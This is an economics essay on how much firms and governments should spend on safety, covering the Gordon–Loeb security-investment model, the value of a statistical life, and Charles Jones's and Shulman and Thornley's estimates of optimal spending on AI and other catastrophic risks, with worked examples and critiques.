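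In 2014, Nassim Taleb and colleagues proposed a version of the precautionary principle that applies only to ruin, meaning irreversible harm that could spread through a whole system. They would forbid an activity that might cause ruin unless its supporters could show with near certainty that it was safe. They would still weigh local harms against benefits. Their main reason is that small risks of ruin add up over time. An activity with a 0.1% annual risk of ruin has a 63% chance of causing it within 1,000 years, and no later gain can make up for ruin.

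Deciding which activities to forbid is difficult. Taleb and colleagues applied the principle to genetically modified crops. Weitzman, who also described his theorem as a kind of precautionary principle, judged such crops far less dangerous than climate change because nature has already tried countless combinations of genes. Forbidding one activity can also increase another risk of ruin. A ban on nuclear power might do this if it led to more warming. Applying the principle requires a line between ruin and lesser harm, although Taleb argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that heavy-tailed disasters have no typical size. Human extinction is clearly ruin, but a war or an epidemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be harder to classify.

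## How much a firm and a country should spend on safety

A firm or a country should keep spending on safety as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected loss. Beyond that point, the money would do more good elsewhere. To set the budget, the analyst therefore has to know how much each additional dollar reduces the expected loss, as well as how large that loss is. An expected loss of $10 billion justifies no spending if nothing can reduce it. Evidence on how fast spending lowers the loss is often even scarcer than evidence on the risk.

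### The Gordon–Loeb model

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, applied this principle to computer security. Let L be a firm's mean loss from a breach, z its spending on security, and S(z) the probability of a breach that remains after the spending. The firm minimises its total cost,

S(z)L + z

An extra dollar lowers the expected loss by −S′(z)L, where S′ is the slope of S, so total cost is lowest where −S′(z)L = 1. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it.

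Suppose S(z) = 0.25/(z + 1), with z in millions of dollars, and L is $40 million. With no spending, the chance of a breach is 25% and the expected loss is $10 million. The first million halves the probability and saves $5 million. The second saves $1.7 million and the third only $0.8 million, so the firm should stop somewhere between two and three. Setting the slope to one gives

10/(z + 1)² = 1, so z = √10 − 1 ≈ 2.2

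After spending $2.2 million, the firm has an expected loss of $3.2 million, and its total cost is $5.3 million instead of $10 million.

If L is ten times larger, the best spending is √100 − 1, or $9 million, which is about four times as much. The budget here grows roughly with the square root of the loss, so an error in L produces a proportionally smaller error in the budget. Underestimating L costs more than overestimating it. A firm that believes L is $40 million when it is $400 million will spend $2.2 million and have a total cost of $34 million, $15 million more than necessary. A firm that makes the opposite mistake wastes less than $5 million. If the two values are equally likely, the mean expected loss is $55 million and the best budget is $6.4 million, which is closer to the higher of the two budgets.

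Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable systems aren't always the ones most worth protecting. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending pays only if the initial chance of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range the system is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much. They give the case of a company trying to sell a division, where so many people know about the plan that monitoring them all would be expensive and achieve little.

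### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb proved the model's best-known result, that for two broad families of S the best budget never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss before any spending. In the example, the best budget is 22% of that loss, and for any function of that form it is at most 25%.

The rule holds whenever S is log-convex, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). This means that each extra dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller one. The proof is short. At the best spending z*, the last dollar prevents one dollar of loss, so it removes a fraction 1/(S(z*)L) of the remaining risk. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. If r is the share of the original risk that remains, then

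ln(1/r) ≥ z*/(S(z*)L)

Since S(z*) = rS(0), this becomes

z*/(S(0)L) ≤ r ln(1/r)

The left-hand side is the best budget as a share of the original expected loss. The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1/e when r = 1/e.

For other functions, the best spending can exceed the ceiling. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases in which the firm can remove almost all of the risk for a fixed sum. In a simplified version, S(z) = 0.25(1 − z/10)² up to $10 million, and no risk remains beyond that. With L at $40 million, the best spending is $5 million, half the expected loss. Later dollars remove a larger percentage of the remaining risk than earlier ones. In Willemson's examples, the best spending can get arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss under Gordon and Loeb's own assumptions, and to 100% without a technical condition on the smoothness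 of S.

The ceiling is also unreliable when protection can only be bought in large pieces. If a firm can remove a $10 million expected loss only by replacing a whole system for $9 million, it should pay the $9 million. Many AI safety measures could be like this, since a half-secured data centre may provide no protection.

A firm that follows the model still spends too little from society's point of view if other people bear some of the harm. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension that applies the 37% ceiling to the total loss, including the part outsiders bear. Suppose the breach in the example would also cost customers $120 million. The best amount to spend for the firm and its customers combined is then $5.3 million, but the firm has reason to spend only $2.2 million.

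### Heavy tails and risk aversion

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model. They assumed that a firm cares only about averages, and wrote that this assumption becomes unrealistic when a loss is immense.

The formula depends on the mean loss, which a firm can't estimate well when losses are heavy-tailed. Suppose losses from a breach follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $13.3 million. With a tail exponent of 1.5, the mean is $40 million and the best spending is $2.2 million, as before. With an exponent of 1.1, the mean is $147 million and the best spending is $5.1 million. With an exponent of 1 or below, the formula has no finite answer, the same difficulty that Weitzman found for climate damage.

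A heavy tail also changes what the firm should buy. With an exponent of 1.1, only 0.6% of breaches cost more than 100 times the minimum. If the firm could cap every loss at that amount, by dividing its network into sealed parts or keeping backups offline, it would remove 57% of the expected loss even if it prevented no breaches. The Gordon–Loeb model can't represent such measures, because it assumes that spending changes only the probability of a breach.

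Gordon and Loeb say that risk aversion raises the best level of spending, which is usually but not always true. Suppose a firm has $50 million of assets and values each outcome by the logarithm of what it has left. In the original example, its best spending is $3.1 million, compared with $2.2 million for a risk-neutral firm. If it has only $42 million of assets, its best spending falls to $1.4 million, because a breach would leave it with at most $2 million, and each dollar spent on prevention would leave it with one less when it most needed money. A firm in that position should buy insurance or build up a reserve first.

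### The value of a statistical life

A country that applies the same principle to disasters has to compare money with deaths. Government agencies do this with the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, that value is the $10 million they would together pay to prevent one expected death.

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, describes two ways to find out what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. Researchers can ask them or observe their behaviour, such as how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs and what they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, and European agencies on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of a statistical life for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range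 of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

These figures come from small risks and can't hold for large ones. Nobody with an ordinary income could pay $10 million to avoid certain death. At that rate, avoiding even a 1% risk would be worth $100,000 per person, which is more than US GDP per person (about $85,000). People could pay that much only over many years, and each further cut in their living standards would hurt more than the last.

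### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) used the value of a statistical life to calculate how much the United States should spend to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. He began with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US lost nearly 4% of GDP as people and governments limited economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

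Jones didn't want to rely on the comparison, and it is a loose one. The 0.3% died despite the sacrifice, so that figure doesn't measure how many deaths the sacrifice prevented. There is also little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Using an early mortality estimate of 0.44%, Jones and two other economists had earlier calculated that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

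His model has one decision. A country spends a share x of its income y on safety for T years, and at the end of that time it faces a single risk of extinction, δ(x). It chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where u is the well-being people get from what they consume, V is the well-being of the rest of their lives, and β discounts the future. The risk falls with spending according to

δ(x) = δ₀(1 − φ + φe^(−ax))

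Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and a measures how effective the spending is. Jones sets a using ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on reducing it.

In his baseline, the risk is 1% and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. A life is worth $10 million, the danger comes after ten years, and future generations are given no weight. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

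Since nobody knows the true values, Jones ran 10 million simulations. Each one drew a risk between 0% and 2%, a removable share between 0% and 100%, a ξ between 0% and 99%, a life value between $5 million and $15 million, and a period of 5 to 20 years, with every value in each range equally likely.

| Simulation | Average best spending (share of GDP) | Runs in which it is zero | Runs in which it is at least 1% |
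|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only, risk up to 2% | 8.1% | 33% | 65% |
| Also counting a future population as large as today's | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
| Present people only, risk up to 10% | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, even for people who care only about themselves. The best spending is zero when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. His approximate test is whether

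ξ × T × W < 1

where W is the value of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, W is 0.6 and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money worked a fifth as well, the product would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. The same is true if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

The 8.1% figure is the average of the best budgets in 10 million worlds where everyone knows the risk. A real country has to choose one budget without knowing the risk, so the average isn't itself a recommended budget. In the firm's example with two equally likely values of L, the best budgets are $2.2 million and $9 million, which average $5.6 million, but the best single budget is $6.4 million.

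### A problem with the units

Jones's baseline fails the dollar-for-dollar test. In slides from August 2025, Jones notes that spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That costs about $85,000 per person and lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.25 percentage points, which comes to $34 million per life saved. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, save lives at about $25 million each, so a country that values a life at $10 million shouldn't spend them.

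Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. In the model, removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only about 1.2 years of GDP, and this programme removes a third of that risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and the spending lasts T years, but the equation subtracts only one year of lost well-being. Multiplying that loss by T removes T from the test for zero spending, so the product in the baseline falls from 3 to 0.3. The table solves Jones's equations with and without the correction. His paper doesn't include the rows for risks of 5% and 10%.

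| Case | Best spending, original equations | Best spending, counting all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk (baseline) | 15.8% of GDP | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% risk | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 1% risk, counting one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |

By a rough calculation, the correction would raise the share of simulations with zero spending from a third to about five in six, or to about half if the risk can be as high as 10%. The finding that spending 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios would then no longer hold for people who count only their own lives and put the risk at 2% or less. Jones repeats that finding in the abstract of his published chapter.

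Large spending may still be justified, because the corrected answer is positive once the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, although the survey asked about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and set no ten-year limit. American spending would also protect people elsewhere. If the US counted all eight billion lives, the baseline figure of $34 million per life would fall to about $1.4 million.

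The model's weakest assumption is about how much safety spending reduces risk. Jones sets this by guessing the effect of spending an entire year's GDP, which is a poor guide to the effect of the first few billion dollars. Those would go to the most promising work and could be far more effective than the formula implies. A break-even calculation avoids the guess. There are about 340 million Americans, so if each life is valued at $10 million, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $34 trillion.

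| Total spending | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even | As a share of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 340,000 | 0.03% |
| $100 billion | 1 in 34,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% of GDP for ten years ($3.1 trillion) | 1 in 1,100 | 9% |
| 8.1% of GDP for ten years ($25 trillion) | 1 in 135 | 74% |

The first two rows look easy to meet, if there are useful projects to fund. The last would require removing three-quarters of the risk. At the end of his slides, Jones proposes spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, which is less than his averages. Spending that much for ten years would have to remove about 3% of a 1% risk.

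### Extinction compared with many separate deaths

Jones treats extinction as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. The Yale economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepted his main conclusion but doubted that people's willingness to pay works this way. She looked at what the US spends to guard against asteroids, another extinction risk.

In 2022, NASA tested asteroid deflection by striking a harmless asteroid with a spacecraft and changing its path. Chevalier estimates, generously, that the US programme cost $3 billion. She guesses that it halved the danger to the US, lowering the chance that an asteroid wipes out the population within ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. On these figures, the programme saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at $0.75 million each. Jones values a life at $7.5 million, which allows for people having fewer years left when the danger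 arrives. Using $0.75 million instead would make the best level of spending zero in his baseline, even in the original equations.

It doesn't follow that Americans value their lives less when everyone would die together. In a 2023 survey, 60% wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority, and only 9% opposed it. Chevalier suggests that voters may find it hard to judge whether a government is spending enough on a very unlikely disaster. This would be even harder for AI, because experts disagree about the probability.

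She also points out that countries can free-ride. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government could give vaccines to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents extinction protects everyone, so each country has a reason to let others pay. If the US slowed its AI development, a poorer country might even speed up its own to take advantage. This is a larger version of the problem between the firm and its customers, and it means that national spending could be far too low even if every government calculated correctly.

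### Unknown returns and rival uses

Jones asks in his title how much to spend, but his paper doesn't list what to spend it on. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an online post about the paper, objected that someone has to model how much risk reduction each dollar buys. Jones's model includes this as ξ, but he assumes its value. In his slides, he calls the simple calculation based on the value of life incomplete unless one also considers how effective mitigation is.

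Danial Lashkari (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, made a similar point in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, at the conference where Jones presented the paper. The costs of fighting Covid were well defined, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Lashkari also questioned the surveys behind the risk estimates, which may suffer from framing effects and overconfidence.

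He suggested that a cautious government might follow the maximin rule from the climate debate and plan for the worst plausible probability. That would raise the budget if only the size of the risk were uncertain. But the effectiveness of spending is also uncertain, and in the worst case the money achieves nothing. A government that applied maximin to both would spend nothing, because it would assume that spending makes its citizens poorer without reducing the risk. The rule is therefore useful only if the government already has good evidence that the money will work.

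Lashkari also criticised the assumption that the budget is decided only once. A government learns about the danger as AI develops, so if there is time to change course, it could start with a moderate budget and revise it, as with gradual emissions cuts. Early spending is especially valuable when it produces information, for example by funding tests of whether a control method works.

A further objection is that the same money could save more lives elsewhere. Suppose a health charity in a poor country can save a life for $5,000. To do as well, $10 billion spent on AI safety would have to save two million lives worldwide on average, by cutting the risk of extinction by about one in 4,000. That is more than 80 times the cut needed to break even when counting only American lives, valued at $10 million each. However, the charity couldn't keep saving lives at that price if it were given trillions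 of dollars, and US agencies don't normally choose between protecting Americans and saving lives abroad. The comparison matters most to a donor who is free to give to either.

### The benefits of AI

Safety spending may also delay the benefits of AI. Joshua Gans, in *i think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI progress dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right that slowing AI is the only known way, the main downside of safety is lost growth and medical advances, which Jones's model doesn't include. Lashkari likewise notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how AI develops.

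Jones studied this trade-off in a 2024 paper, supposing that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. The risk people should accept depends on η, the measure of risk aversion in the climate models. If η is 1, they should accept a risk of up to 33%. If it is 2 or 3, the limit drops to 2% or less, because a fourth television adds little to a rich person's life compared with what they would lose by dying.

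People should accept more risk if AI also cures diseases. With η at 3, they should accept a risk of about 25% if AI would halve the death rate, because to someone who cares only about staying alive, dying of cancer is no better than being killed by AI. *The AI Dilemma*, an online extension of the 2024 paper, adds the options of pausing to work on safety and growing without AI. Both weaken the case for accepting a high risk, since they allow progress without dangerous AI now.

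Suppose AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year. Each year of delay would then lead to extra deaths equal to 0.5% of the population, so a one-year pause has to lower the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point to save more lives than it loses. The case for a pause is stronger if one counts years of life instead of lives, because people who die of disease are mostly old, and stronger still if one counts future generations. Safety research that doesn't delay AI avoids these extra deaths. The benefits of AI strengthen the case for such research, because longer and richer lives are more valuable to protect.

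Jones answers some of these doubts in an interview with Gilson (2026). He says even a 1% risk to everyone's life justifies spending large sums, so nobody has to believe disaster is nearly certain before acting. He admits he can't give the exact amount, but says the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He also accepts that AI companies have strong reasons to keep racing, because each may think it is safer than its rivals and that slowing down alone would change nothing. A tax on the chips used for AI could raise money for safety research, and international agreements could limit the race, as they have for nuclear weapons.

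These replies deal with the size of the risk and with who should pay. They don't establish how much risk a dollar removes.

### Shulman and Thornley's list of measures

Shulman and Thornley instead start with things a government could buy. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Using published estimates of 5%, 3% and 10% respectively for the next century, they calculate a combined risk of 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. This gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

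They list measures that would together cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and judge that these would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is ordinary cost-benefit analysis:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the measures save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans on average.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest official figure, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
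3. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though each of these choices is cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that cut, the department's main estimate of the value of a life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans who are already alive, so the argument doesn't depend on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley consider that an advantage, because voters wouldn't accept extreme sacrifices for people who may never exist.

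The 0.1-point cut in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours, and suggest that the measures would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That seems plausible for the whole package, but we can infer little about AI from it. Of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics, including a network to search waste water for new diseases. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion over the decade.

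At their cautious prices, that $10 billion would have to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by about one in 65,000 to pay for itself. This claim is much easier to defend than Jones's, but the budget is also much smaller. Spending at Jones's 1% of GDP would reach $10 billion in less than two weeks.

The two approaches differ most in their estimates of how effectively spending reduces risk. In Jones's baseline, lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points costs about a third of a year's GDP, or $10 trillion. Shulman and Thornley expect the same reduction to cost less than $400 billion, about 25 times less. Their estimate covers three kinds of catastrophe and includes cheap measures that nobody has tried, while Jones's formula covers only AI. Still, a 25-fold difference in cost is enough to determine whether a country should spend a great deal or nothing.

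### What is spent now

Actual spending on AI safety is hard to add up, partly because developers also do some of this work to make their products reliable. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, may make it both safer and easier to sell. An analyst who counts all such work will get a far larger total than one who counts only research on catastrophic risks.

Only partial figures for current spending are available. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that Congress and the president were cutting spending on AI risk in the 2026 budget while keeping asteroid defence, which costs about $300 million a year. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) claims that spending is too low by a factor of more than 1,000. The post's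 range for Jones's recommendation starts at $290 billion a year, so a gap that large would put current spending below $290 million. This is an anonymous author's estimate, not an audited total.

For scale, Lashkari puts US spending on preventing and limiting climate change at 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, and all investment in AI at about 1% of GDP in 2025. Jones's minimum would have roughly matched all American investment in AI that year. A field that has been spending millions couldn't use $310 billion well in the first year, because it would need time to find and train researchers. A government could instead raise the budget in steps, starting with the projects most likely to work, and measure what each step achieves before paying for the next.
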